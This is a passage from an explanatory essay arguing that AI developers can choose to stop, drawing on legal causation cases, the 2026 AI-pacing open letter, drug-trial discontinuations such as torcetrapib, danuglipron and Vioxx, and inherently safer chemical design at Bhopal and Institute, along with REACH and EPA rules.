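Some courts have also rejected the excuse that other companies were doing the same thing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill anyway. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

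An American dispute over coal tested the factual side of the argument. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land for mining, had approved four leases in Wyoming containing about two billion tons of coal. It claimed that refusing them would make no real difference to carbon emissions because power stations would burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a federal appeals court rejected this assumption because the bureau had not supported it with evidence and because it contradicted basic economics. Taking a large supply of cheap coal off the market should raise the price and lead some buyers to use less coal or switch to another fuel.

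The court did not decide that nothing would replace the coal, and it left the leases in force while the bureau redid its analysis. The ruling is useful because it turns a yes-or-no question into one about quantity. If other mines replaced 80% of the coal, refusing the leases would still keep the remaining 20% in the ground. (In 2025 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental reviews, so a court might now be slower to intervene, but the economic point stands.)

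AI resembles coal in that losing one supplier would probably raise prices and reduce use, because only a few companies offer the most capable models and they need scarce computing power to run them. But copying a downloadable model costs almost nothing, while every ton of coal has to be mined. Nearly perfect replacement is therefore believable for a capability that an open model already has. A developer working on a capability that no model has yet is in much the same position as the bureau, and owes the public an estimate of how much its rivals would replace and how soon.

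### "We cannot stop alone" and "no one can stop"

Suppose all five firms in the worked example continue because each expects the other four to continue. Each may be right about its rivals, but that does not make the outcome inevitable, because all five could stop together. The essay from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* accepts that one company cannot usefully stop alone but rejects the claim that no one can stop. It therefore calls for governments to impose a globally coordinated halt without giving AI companies a veto.

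Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* describes the companies' problem as a prisoner's dilemma. In this example from game theory, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped. An agreement to stop is fragile because each side gains by breaking it.

If developers really fear a catastrophe that would kill their own staff along with everyone else, the situation may be more hopeful. Each would prefer to slow down if the others did too, and would continue only for fear of slowing down alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game. An agreement can hold if each side can check that the others are keeping to it, because nobody wants to break it first.

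The calls for coordination in 2026 largely took this form. "Pacing the Frontier", the open letter from AI company employees, appeared on 28 July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives. By 2 August there were 1,324 signatories, including Pachocki and Safe Superintelligence's Ilya Sutskever (Willison, 2026). According to the Center for AI Safety, the letter acknowledges that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down alone. It therefore asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, which would have to include a way to verify that everyone was complying.

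OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter's call for the ability to slow down, but the letter does not commit any company to doing so. OpenAI's statement of support, quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, is an example of external-trend framing. The company wrote that at some point "AI acceleration for frontier model development may be so high" that the whole world has to slow it down. Here OpenAI does not mention who is causing the acceleration, and it makes the world responsible for slowing it, though it later offers to help develop the means.

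Governments can make the companies' argument about rival countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Axios quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying. An official in Beijing could say the same about Washington. Bessent's claim is again an objection to pausing alone, and an agreement between the two countries would resolve it if each could verify what the other was doing. Such agreements have worked for at least one dangerous product. DuPont gave up making CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, once a treaty was restricting its competitors too.

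The claim that "no one can stop" is false within a single country. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline. That intervention affected only finished models from one company, so it was far from a coordinated slowdown, but it shows that a government can make a frontier developer withdraw a product it would otherwise have kept available.

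A company that says it cannot stop alone has a good reason to support rules that would bind its rivals too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complains that technology companies often call for restraint while paying lobbyists to prevent it, and points to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. A company can have good reasons to object to a particular bill, but audits are one way competitors could learn whether OpenAI was keeping an agreement. Without some such check, each competitor can keep arguing that the others would build it anyway.

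## Drug development, where stopping is a routine outcome

Drug companies race each other too, and a company that abandons a drug may see a rival sell a similar one. They still abandon more than nine in ten of the treatments they begin testing in people. They expect most of their products to fail and decide at each stage whether to continue, which makes the industry a useful comparison for AI even without the drug-style licensing of models that some proposals call for.

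### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

In the United States, a company first tests a candidate drug on cells and animals, partly to work out a safe first dose for people. It then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to begin human trials. The application contains the animal results, detailed plans for the first trials and information about manufacturing, as the physician Peter Attia explains. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the company can start the trials.

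| Stage | What the company does | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal studies | Looks for toxic effects and works out a first dose | The company |
| Application to begin human trials | Sends the FDA its results and plans | The company, or the FDA through a clinical hold |
| Phase 1 | Gives rising doses to a small group, often 20 to 100 healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety | The company, the FDA, or the ethics board that approved the trial |
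| Phase 2 | Treats up to several hundred patients, to find a dose and see whether the drug seems to work | The same, and a monitoring board can advise stopping if the trial has one |
| Phase 3 | Treats hundreds or thousands of patients, usually comparing the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment | The same, and a monitoring board is more common |
| Review | Submits all its evidence and asks for approval | The company by withdrawing its application, or the FDA by refusing it |
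| Sale | Reports side effects and carries out any further studies the FDA requires | The company by withdrawing the drug, or the FDA by withdrawing its approval |

A clinical hold is an FDA order to delay a trial or suspend one that is under way. The FDA can impose a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk. It can also impose one simply because the company has not supplied enough information to judge the risk. The FDA tells the company what is wrong, and the trial cannot go ahead until the FDA agrees that the company has fixed the problem.

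Many holds are short. In October 2024 the FDA put a hold on Novavax's planned trials of a flu vaccine and a combined flu and COVID vaccine, because one person who had received the combined vaccine in an earlier trial had reported nerve damage. Novavax sent more information showing that the person had a different disease with no known link to vaccination, and the FDA lifted the hold in less than a month. The hold had a condition for ending it, and the FDA decided when Novavax had met it. Anthropic's policy doesn't set a condition for ending a voluntary pause or have anyone outside the company decide when the pause should end.

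Large trials usually also have a data monitoring board, a group of doctors and statisticians from outside the company. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug, and the company normally doesn't look either, but the board compares the groups' results at planned intervals. It can advise stopping because the drug is harming people, because it has no realistic chance of working, or because it works so well that it would be wrong to keep it from the comparison group. The company makes the final decision, but if it ignored such advice it would have to explain itself to the FDA and the ethics boards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is also advisory, but its members are OpenAI's own leaders.

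### How many drugs fail, and why

*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) covers 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023, each defined as one drug for one disease. Of these programmes, 47.3% passed Phase 1, 28% of those passed Phase 2, and 55% of those passed Phase 3. Regulators approved 91.8% of the applications that followed. The figures below apply these rates to 1,000 programmes.

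| Stage | Programmes that enter | Programmes that end here |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,000 | 527 |
| Phase 2 | 473 | 341 |
| Phase 3 | 132 | 59 |
| Review | 73 | 6 |
| Approved | 67 | |

About 93% of drug programmes never reach approval. For each one that fails at the final review, about 150 have ended earlier, mostly because the company chose to stop. The regulator still matters, because a company has little reason to pay for a Phase 3 trial if it expects a refusal.

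The success rate has fallen from the 10.4% reported in a widely cited 2014 paper, but it has recently been stable. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports no industry-wide change from the year before. The figure also depends on what counts as a success. If a company tests one drug for three diseases and wins approval for one, Chancellor's method counts two failures. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, instead counted a drug's first approval for any disease and found an average success rate of 14.3% at large companies.

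Most drug candidates fail for biological reasons. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) combined studies going back to 1963 and attributed about 77% of failures to the drug's effects in the body, chiefly that it didn't work or wasn't safe. Commercial, strategic and undisclosed reasons made up most of the rest. Several of the researchers belong to groups that promote alternatives to animal testing, but they registered their method in advance. Medical Xpress (2022) cites an analysis that attributes 40–50% of failures to a lack of efficacy, around 30% to toxicity or side effects, and 10–15% to the way the body absorbs and processes the drug, leaving roughly a tenth for commercial reasons and poor planning.

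Statistics on stopped trials look very different. Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, classified the reasons given for 28,561 trials that ended early. The most common was too few volunteers, at 37%. Only 7.6% stopped because of negative results such as a lack of efficacy, and 3.4% because of safety or side effects. The two sets of figures are compatible because a trial that runs to its planned end counts as completed even if it shows that the drug doesn't work. Few trials end early on the advice of a monitoring board. Among 312 discontinued trials in China, 11 ended this way, mainly for serious safety concerns, according to *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials*.

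Companies' stated reasons may also be incomplete. AdisInsight's *Discontinued and Suspended clinical trials in 2024* recorded 226 trials that ended or paused for strategic reasons in the first seven months of the year, and 65 that did so because the drug had not proved effective or safe. A "strategic" decision can partly reflect private doubts about a drug. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues unexpectedly found that even trials reported as stopped for poor recruitment tended to have weaker genetic evidence behind the treatment.

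These numbers make stopping look easier than it is. A drug that doesn't work is nearly worthless to its maker because the FDA won't approve it, so giving up early saves money. Chancellor thinks companies should celebrate an effective early discontinuation as a sign of progress. Stopping is harder when a drug seems to work and could earn billions but might be dangerous.

### Torcetrapib

In 2006 Pfizer's best-selling product was Lipitor, which lowers "bad" cholesterol and was due to lose its patent protection within a few years. Pfizer hoped to follow it with torcetrapib, which raises "good" cholesterol by blocking a protein called CETP. People with more good cholesterol tend to have fewer heart attacks, so a drug that raised it seemed likely to save lives.

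Pfizer ran a trial of 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. Half took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, and half took atorvastatin alone. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) reports that the measures that were quickest to check had improved substantially after a year. In the torcetrapib group, good cholesterol had risen by 72% and bad cholesterol had fallen by 25%.

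But by the start of December 2006, 82 people taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have arisen by chance less than 1% of the time. The monitoring board advised Pfizer to stop the trial, and Pfizer announced on 2 December that it was doing so. It also ended the entire torcetrapib programme, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors. Pfizer had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, but the median follow-up was 550 days when the trial stopped.

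By then Pfizer had spent about $800 million on torcetrapib. Two days before the announcement, the company's chief executive had told investors that the drug would be among the most important compounds of its generation. Pfizer's shares fell by about a tenth when the market reopened.

In the final count, 93 patients on torcetrapib had died, compared with 59 in the other group, or about 1.2% against 0.8%. Barter and colleagues calculated a hazard ratio of 1.58 for death from any cause (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.19), meaning that patients on torcetrapib died at 1.58 times the rate of the others. For major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, the ratio was 1.25 (1.09 to 1.44). A doctor with 50 patients on torcetrapib would probably not have noticed the danger. Detecting it required a large trial with a comparison group, and people whose job was to compare the two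 groups.

Nobody knew why the drug was killing people. It had raised blood pressure and disturbed the balance of salts in the blood, but Barter and colleagues couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful. Pfizer could have proposed a safeguard, such as a lower dose or another drug to control blood pressure, but it chose avoidance without waiting for an explanation.

Pfizer's rivals carried on with drugs of the same type. Eli Lilly's evacetrapib also improved cholesterol levels, but a monitoring board advised ending its trial because 12.9% of patients on the drug had a major cardiovascular event, compared with 12.8% on placebo, according to *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease*. Merck's anacetrapib reduced heart attacks slightly in a trial of about 30,000 people, but in 2017 Merck decided not to apply for approval. If Pfizer expected others to keep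 trying after it stopped, it was right. But each rival had to produce its own evidence, and neither their drugs nor Pfizer's reached the market.

### Danuglipron

Pfizer stopped torcetrapib after a clear excess of deaths, but it had much less evidence of harm in April 2025, when it dropped danuglipron, a weight-loss pill that imitates the gut hormone GLP-1. Pfizer reported that one participant in a study of different doses had a potential liver injury caused by the drug. The participant had no symptoms, and the injury resolved after they stopped taking the pill. More than 1,400 people had been in danuglipron trials, and signs of liver stress were about as common among them as with approved drugs of the same class.

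The danuglipron studies had otherwise met their main goals by finding a once-daily dose that Pfizer thought could compete in Phase 3. Pfizer still discontinued the drug after reviewing "the totality of information", including recent input from regulators.

One case can matter this much because so many people might eventually take a weight-loss drug. If danuglipron did cause the injury, the best estimate of the rate is 1 in 1,400, or about 700 per million users. With only one case, that estimate is very uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 20 to 4,000 per million. Among 10 million users, that would be 200 to 40,000 injuries, some of which might not be mild. Even if none of the 1,400 participants had been injured, a rate of 2,000 per million would still have been possible.

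Safety was probably not the only reason. Reuters' *Pfizer ends development of weight-loss pill danuglipron* reports that Pfizer had dropped a twice-daily version in late 2023 because most patients left a trial over side effects such as nausea and vomiting. Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk were already selling successful injections of the same class, so a late pill with a possible liver problem would have been hard to sell. Pfizer's statement doesn't say how much each reason mattered.

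Dropping danuglipron still set Pfizer back. Analysts at BMO Capital Markets wrote that it "sends the company back to the starting block" in obesity drugs, according to BioSpace's *Pfizer Drops Lead Obesity Asset After Liver Safety Concerns, Overall Review*. But Pfizer kept working on other weight-loss drugs, and later in 2025 it bought Metsera, which was developing several, in a deal worth up to $10 billion. Like OpenAI when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, Pfizer refused to go ahead with one product but still wanted to sell something like it.

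### Benefits and risks, for a stated use

Before a drug can go on sale, the FDA must conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), a guide for companies, explains how it decides. A company applies for approval to treat a particular condition in a particular group of people, and the FDA weighs the benefits and risks for that group when the drug is used as the label directs.

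Consider a hypothetical pill that causes liver failure in 10 of every 10,000 people who take it for a year. It prevents 60 deaths per 10,000 people who have already had a heart attack, but only 4 per 10,000 healthy people. The FDA could approve the pill for the first group and refuse it for the second, although the pill and its dangers are the same. The company couldn't win approval for the second group by citing the general value of preventing heart disease. American doctors may still prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but the company may not promote it for those uses.

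FDA regulations require the company to explain in its application "why the benefits exceed the risks" and to support the claimed benefits with substantial evidence, which normally means controlled trials. If the company doesn't know whether its drug is safe enough, it doesn't get approval. Under frontier developers' frameworks, by contrast, stricter measures often begin only after tests show that a model has crossed a threshold.

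Trials compare the new drug with a placebo, an existing treatment or both. US law doesn't require a new drug to be better than those already on sale, but the FDA considers what else patients could take. It accepts more risk in a drug for a serious disease with no good treatment than in one that has many safer alternatives or is meant to prevent illness in healthy people.

Suppose a rival already sells a heart pill that causes liver failure in 30 of every 10,000 people, and that many healthy people take it. A marginal risk argument would favour the new pill, because everyone who switched to it would cut their risk of liver failure by two-thirds. The FDA could still refuse to approve the new pill for healthy people, since it would cause 10 liver failures for every 4 deaths it prevented. The rival's record would be a reason to investigate the rival, but it would not make the new pill's benefits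 outweigh its harms.

A worse rival can sometimes help a drug's application. If the rival were the only treatment for a deadly disease, the FDA would count the new drug's greater safety as an advantage. But the maker would still have to prove that the new drug worked and that its benefits outweighed its risks. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework, by contrast, allows OpenAI to loosen its safeguards partly because a competitor's are weaker. The FDA is also less willing to accept risk in a new drug when a good one already exists, because patients can already get help, whereas AI developers tend to treat capable rival models as a reason to accept more risk.

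The FDA sometimes also considers harm to people other than patients, such as misuse of opioid painkillers and accidental exposure among people not meant to take them. An ordinary company risk register leaves out this kind of harm to outsiders.

The FDA has no formula for its assessment, which it describes as a "qualitative, subjective judgment". That phrase could equally describe how OpenAI decides whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk, but the FDA, unlike OpenAI, doesn't profit from selling the product it assesses.

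### Vioxx

In 1999, Merck began selling Vioxx, an FDA-approved arthritis painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. A trial reported the following year compared it with naproxen, one of the older drugs, in about 8,000 patients. By the final count, 20 patients on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen had heart attacks. The published article included only 17 of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx.

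Merck's explanation was that naproxen protects the heart, which would mean that Vioxx was harmless and only looked bad in comparison. The trial compared Vioxx with naproxen and had no placebo group, so it couldn't show whether Vioxx was raising the number of heart attacks or naproxen was lowering it. Merck kept selling Vioxx while this main question was unresolved. In 2002 the FDA and Merck added information about heart risks to the label. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003.

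The answer came from a trial that Merck was running to see whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. This one did have a placebo group. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or other event involving a blood clot, compared with 26 on placebo. A monitoring board advised Merck to end the trial, and on 30 September 2004 Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. About 20 million Americans had taken it. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Merck denied fault, but in 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits.

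The board worked as it had with torcetrapib, but five years too late. Trials before approval are often too small or too short to detect a modest rise in a common problem like heart attacks. The company that hopes to sell the drug also runs most of these trials and analyses the results. Once a drug is approved, the company no longer has to make the case for selling it, and sales continue until someone makes the case for stopping them. At the time of Vioxx, the FDA couldn't order a new warning on the label and had to negotiate the wording with Merck. In 2007, Congress gave it the power to require label changes and further safety studies.

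Even the withdrawal of Vioxx was debatable. In February 2005, a panel of FDA advisers voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market, since some patients did badly on every other painkiller, but Merck never brought it back.

### The cost of waiting

People also die because of caution. If a drug would save 10,000 lives a year, 10,000 more people die for each year of extra testing. Those people are much harder to identify than someone who had a heart attack while taking Vioxx, and their families have nobody to sue. A regulator who worries about blame will therefore tend to be too slow to approve drugs.

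Long testing is also expensive. Filipova and colleagues cite estimates that each successful drug takes more than 13 years and costs up to $6 billion, with about three-quarters of the research cost spent on failures. The cost of these failures probably discourages companies from trying some treatments. Chancellor worries that a company determined to avoid failures would develop only close copies of existing drugs. He suggests that a falling success rate might partly be good news, because it could mean that companies are taking on harder diseases.

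In a 2019 paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, the economists Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat tried to calculate how strict the FDA should be. Trials conventionally allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work, whatever the disease. The economists weighed the harm from bad approvals against the harm from missed cures, and found that the best limit was between 24% and 28% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was below 2%. The conventional limit was therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

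The FDA does adjust its demands somewhat. Under accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours, while it carries out further trials. Some of these drugs later turn out not to help patients live longer or feel better, and the company or the FDA then has to withdraw a medicine that people are already using and may believe in.

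## Chemical plants and the choice not to hold a hazardous substance

Unlike a drug, which its maker wants to sell, many of the most dangerous substances in a chemical plant are made only to be turned into something else. A chemical company can therefore sometimes stop holding a hazardous substance and still make its product, and safety engineers expect it to consider this before it designs any safeguards.

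### The order of preference

Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a hazard at its source instead of adding protection around it. It might apply, for example, to a waterworks that disinfects drinking water with chlorine, a poisonous gas.

| Order of preference | What the waterworks could do |
|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Disinfect with ultraviolet light |
| Use less | Keep three cylinders of chlorine on site instead of thirty |
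| Substitute | Use bleach |
| Moderate the conditions | Keep the gas below atmospheric pressure, so that a cracked pipe lets air in before it lets chlorine out |
| Add protection | Seal the building, install gas detectors that close the valves, and train the staff |

Lists of these principles vary a little. Safety+Health's *Inherently Safer Design* puts substitution first and adds simplification, because a process with fewer parts has fewer ways to fail.

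Protective measures fall into three ranked tiers. Passive measures, such as a blast wall, work without any person or device having to act. Active measures, such as an alarm, need power and working parts, and procedural measures, such as a checklist, need people to follow them. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) notes that only the inherent tier prompts a company to consider eliminating or minimising a hazard. The three protective tiers control a hazard that the company has already accepted.

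Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, gave the idea its best-known form in a 1977 lecture, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", which he published the following year. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Trevor Kletz*, the lecture was prompted by the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, an English chemical works, which killed 28 people. Kletz argued that the most effective approach was to eliminate hazards where feasible, rather than rely on safety systems and procedures (summarised by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, AIChE, 2012). He asked whether plants needed large quantities of flammable or toxic materials, and whether less hazardous ones would do (Purdum, in *Fast Facts Podcast*).

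Kletz's questions are simple, but it matters that they come first, because an engineer who begins by asking how to store a substance safely has already decided to store it. A company that treats its own AI development as an external trend skips the same step when it begins by asking which safeguards its next model will need.

### Bhopal

Methyl isocyanate (MIC) is a highly toxic liquid that evaporates easily. It is an intermediate in making carbamate pesticides, meaning that a factory produces it on the way to the final product. The American company Union Carbide began making MIC at Institute, West Virginia, in the 1960s and shipped it to customers around the world. To meet demand, it built another MIC unit at Bhopal, India, which started up in 1980.

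On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate escaped from a storage tank at Bhopal and drifted over nearby neighbourhoods. It killed more than 3,000 people almost immediately. Some estimates put the eventual death toll at 15,000 or more, and the Indian authorities have recorded over half a million injuries.

The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But managers had shut down the refrigeration, workers had disconnected the flare for repairs, and the scrubber could not neutralise so much gas.

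Safeguards often fail together like this, so having several of them gives less protection than it seems to. As an invented example, suppose that a leak starts once every ten years and that each of three safeguards fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand, so a disaster happens about once in 10,000 years. But if management lets all three lapse 5% of the time to save money, a disaster happens about once in 200 years. Keeping less MIC in the tank would limit the harm in either case.

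### The stock at Institute

After Bhopal, Union Carbide closed the MIC unit at Institute for several months and spent $5 million on safety equipment. It also reduced shipments to its American customers, including DuPont. DuPont then developed a way to make its own MIC and turn it into the final product almost instantly, so it no longer had to buy or store any and, in Kletz's terms, had almost none to leak.

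The Institute plant passed through three more owners after 1986 but kept its stock of MIC. By 2008 it belonged to the German company Bayer CropScience and, according to the National Research Council, was the only US plant that made, stored and used large quantities of MIC. It held up to 200,000 pounds (about 90 tonnes), which was enough for ten days of normal production and more than twice what had escaped at Bhopal. The plant kept this buffer because demand for each pesticide varied with the season and repeatedly stopping and starting the MIC unit was inconvenient.

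A university with more than 3,000 students stood next to the site. In the 1990s the owner at the time, Rhône-Poulenc, estimated what would happen if the largest tank released all its contents. Up to nine miles away, the gas concentration would exceed the level nearly everyone could breathe for an hour without life-threatening effects. The corresponding distance for serious or irreversible effects was 28 miles.

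Rhône-Poulenc took this danger seriously. It had a double-walled underground tank, leak detectors, automatic valves and backup power, and it even considered putting a "bubble" over the whole unit. But nearly all of these measures protected against a hazard that the company took as given, even though Union Carbide had made carbaryl, one of the plant's main pesticides, without using MIC until 1978.

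### The explosion of 2008

On 28 August 2008, a runaway chemical reaction burst a pressure vessel in another part of the Institute plant. The explosion killed two workers and injured eight, according to *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011) from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

MIC played no part in the explosion, but a tank that normally held about 17 tonnes of it stood about 70 feet away. Debris struck the steel shield around the tank. The board concluded that debris on a different path could have damaged a vent pipe on the tank and released MIC into the air.

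Most of the board's criticisms concerned training and procedures. Bayer was under pressure to resume production after a long shutdown, and it restarted the unit too early, with inadequately trained staff who departed from the written instructions (Safety+Health's *CSB issues final report on Bayer blast*). The company was also slow to tell emergency services what was happening and had left some safety problems unfixed since 2005, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Multiple safety failures identified in chemical explosion*.

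The shield worked, which supports the case for safeguards. However, the accident killed two people and could have been far worse because of the tank. Better training might have prevented this explosion, but moving or emptying the tank would have removed the danger it added to any explosion nearby.

### How production ended

Bayer announced a $25 million safety programme in August 2009. It planned to remove the tank near the explosion and to cut the maximum stock of MIC by 80%. The cut was easier because Bayer needed less MIC by then. In March 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had decided to ban one of the plant's pesticides, carbofuran, and Bayer had chosen to keep making only two of the others.

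One of those two was aldicarb. In 2010 Bayer agreed with EPA to stop producing it by the end of 2014. On 11 January 2011, nine days before the Chemical Safety Board released its report, Bayer announced that making some of its carbamates was "no longer economically viable" and that it would end MIC production by mid-2012. It still planned to restart the unit and run it until then, but local residents sued in February and a court halted the restart. On 18 March, Bayer said it could no longer expect to be ready for the 2011 growing season and would not make MIC at Institute again.

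Bayer stopped holding the substance, but this is weak evidence that following the order of preference leads companies to do so. The main causes were EPA's decisions about the pesticides, poor economics and a lawsuit. Bayer also eliminated the hazard by giving up the products, a bigger step than DuPont had taken.

### What the owners had considered

After the explosion, Congress directed the Chemical Safety Board to arrange an independent study of MIC at Institute. The National Research Council's committee compared four kinds of option:

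- keeping the existing process
- making the pesticides without MIC
- making MIC and using it up immediately, with no storage
- storing less and rearranging the equipment so that MIC did not have to travel across the site

Over the years, the owners had considered alternatives that would have reduced the production and stock of MIC, but had rejected them because of cost, technological limits, product purity and other problems. The National Research Council found that the owners had tried to reduce the risk, but mostly by adding protection to the existing process instead of changing it. It concluded that neither Bayer nor the earlier owners had carried out a "systematic and complete" assessment of inherently safer processes.

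Some of the records were undated, unsigned handwritten notes. Bayer told the committee that inherent safety was an integral part of its safety reviews, but in practice this depended on what the person leading each review knew. The committee warned that a company could then forget what it had learned and miss later chances to use a safer design. The warning also applies to any organisation whose rules allow it to stop but do not require it to record that it considered stopping.

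The committee did not find that the owners had chosen wrongly. No option was best in every category of cost and benefit, and a full analysis of just one would typically have cost millions of dollars. The committee's four options did not include giving up the pesticides, which is what Bayer did. This was a reasonable reading of the task, since Congress had asked about better ways to make the pesticides, but it shows that an assessment of alternatives can leave out the largest one.

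### When a safer option moves the risk

Chemical companies have long objected that removing one hazard can create another. The waterworks in the earlier example would need many more deliveries if it switched to bleach, and each could end in a road accident. Ultraviolet light would leave no disinfectant in the water to keep it clean on its way to people's taps.

The National Research Council's study supports the objection with examples from the plant at Institute. Making aldicarb without MIC might have produced a less pure product and exposed workers to more hazardous dust. The existing process was riskier for the neighbours because of its large stock of MIC, but it produced less wastewater than the alternatives, which reduced the potential harm to local rivers.

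The committee suggested that companies compare such options using multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision theory. In the simplest version, an analyst scores each option on each factor that matters, weights the factors, and adds up the weighted scores. The scores below are invented but roughly follow the trade-offs at Institute, with 10 being the best.

| | Neighbours' safety | Workers' safety | Clean rivers | Profit | Total with company's weights | Total with neighbours' weights |
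|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing process | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Use up MIC immediately | 8 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Make the pesticide without MIC | 10 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Stop making the pesticide | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |

The company gives profit a weight of 40% and each of the other three criteria 20%. The neighbours give their own safety 60%, workers' safety 20%, and rivers and profit 10% each. The company's total for the existing process is therefore 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 9, or 7.0.

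The two groups agree on every score and still rank the first three options in opposite orders. The method cannot say whose weights are right, but it does make a company reveal its own. The last row matters too. If a regulator ruled out the existing process, this company would rather stop making the pesticide than switch to either alternative, and an analysis without that row would miss this. (The table also leaves out farmers, who might turn to a worse pesticide.)

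Alternatives can shift risk, so a company has good reason to assess them carefully. That possibility does not justify skipping the assessment, because the existing process also has risks and the company needs the comparison to know which are greater.

### REACH

American workplace safety law requires plants with large amounts of dangerous chemicals to identify and control their hazards, but does not require them to consider inherently safer processes. The European Union goes further for some substances, such as certain chemicals that cause cancer. Once a substance is on the authorisation list under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law since 2006, no company may use it after a set date without permission for that specific use.

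To get permission, a company must submit an analysis of alternatives, which covers whether switching to each one would be technically and economically feasible. It also covers the risks of each alternative, which addresses the objection about shifting risk. If the company finds a suitable alternative, it must also submit a plan for switching to it. Applicants usually also describe a "non-use scenario", meaning what they and their customers would do without the substance, which could include closing a production line.

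The European Commission can grant permission if the company shows that it adequately controls the risk. Otherwise, it can do so only if the benefits to society outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. Each permission has a review date, so the company has to justify it again.

The Commission has refused few applications, but the courts have enforced the test. The Commission authorised two lead-based pigments for uses such as road markings, although Sweden argued that safer pigments were already on sale. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the decision because the Commission had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives, and a company's doubts about the alternatives were not enough. The EU's highest court upheld the ruling in 2021.

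REACH would not have required the Institute plant to address this question, even if the plant had been in Europe, because authorisation does not apply to intermediates like MIC. A separate EU law on major accidents covers large stocks of dangerous substances, but it does not require companies to show that they have no alternative before holding them.

### The American rule on safer alternatives

EPA has changed its mind about this question several times. It first required some plants to analyse safer technologies in 2017, but EPA paused key parts of that rule, and most never took effect. It withdrew the requirement in 2019 and brought back a stronger version in 2024. The 2024 rule has three parts, as described in EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026):

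1. Oil refineries and chemical plants with the more hazardous processes must evaluate safer technologies and alternatives.
2. Some of them must also assess whether inherently safer options are practicable. These are plants within a mile of another such plant, refineries that use hydrogen fluoride in a particular process, and plants that have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis.
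3. Plants in this smaller group must adopt at least one practicable passive measure, or something at least as protective.

The rule requires plant operators to consider Kletz's question, but even the third part doesn't require them to give up a substance, because a blast wall can satisfy it.

In February 2026 EPA proposed to drop all three requirements for existing plants. For new processes, it would keep only the initial evaluation but extend it to other industries. As of late September 2026, Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* still described the change as a proposal, so the 2024 rule appears to remain in force. However, plants do not have to comply with these requirements until 10 May 2027, and EPA wants to remove them before then.

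EPA's main argument is that the three requirements would cost too much, at an estimated $209 million or so a year for the smaller group of plants. Accidents at those plants caused about $278 million of measurable damage a year between 2014 and 2023, so the rule would have to prevent 75% of the damage to pay for itself. EPA knows of no data suggesting that it would prevent even half. It adds that reportable accidents across all the plants it regulates under this programme fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023. It also says that owners are best placed to judge when a safer technology makes sense.

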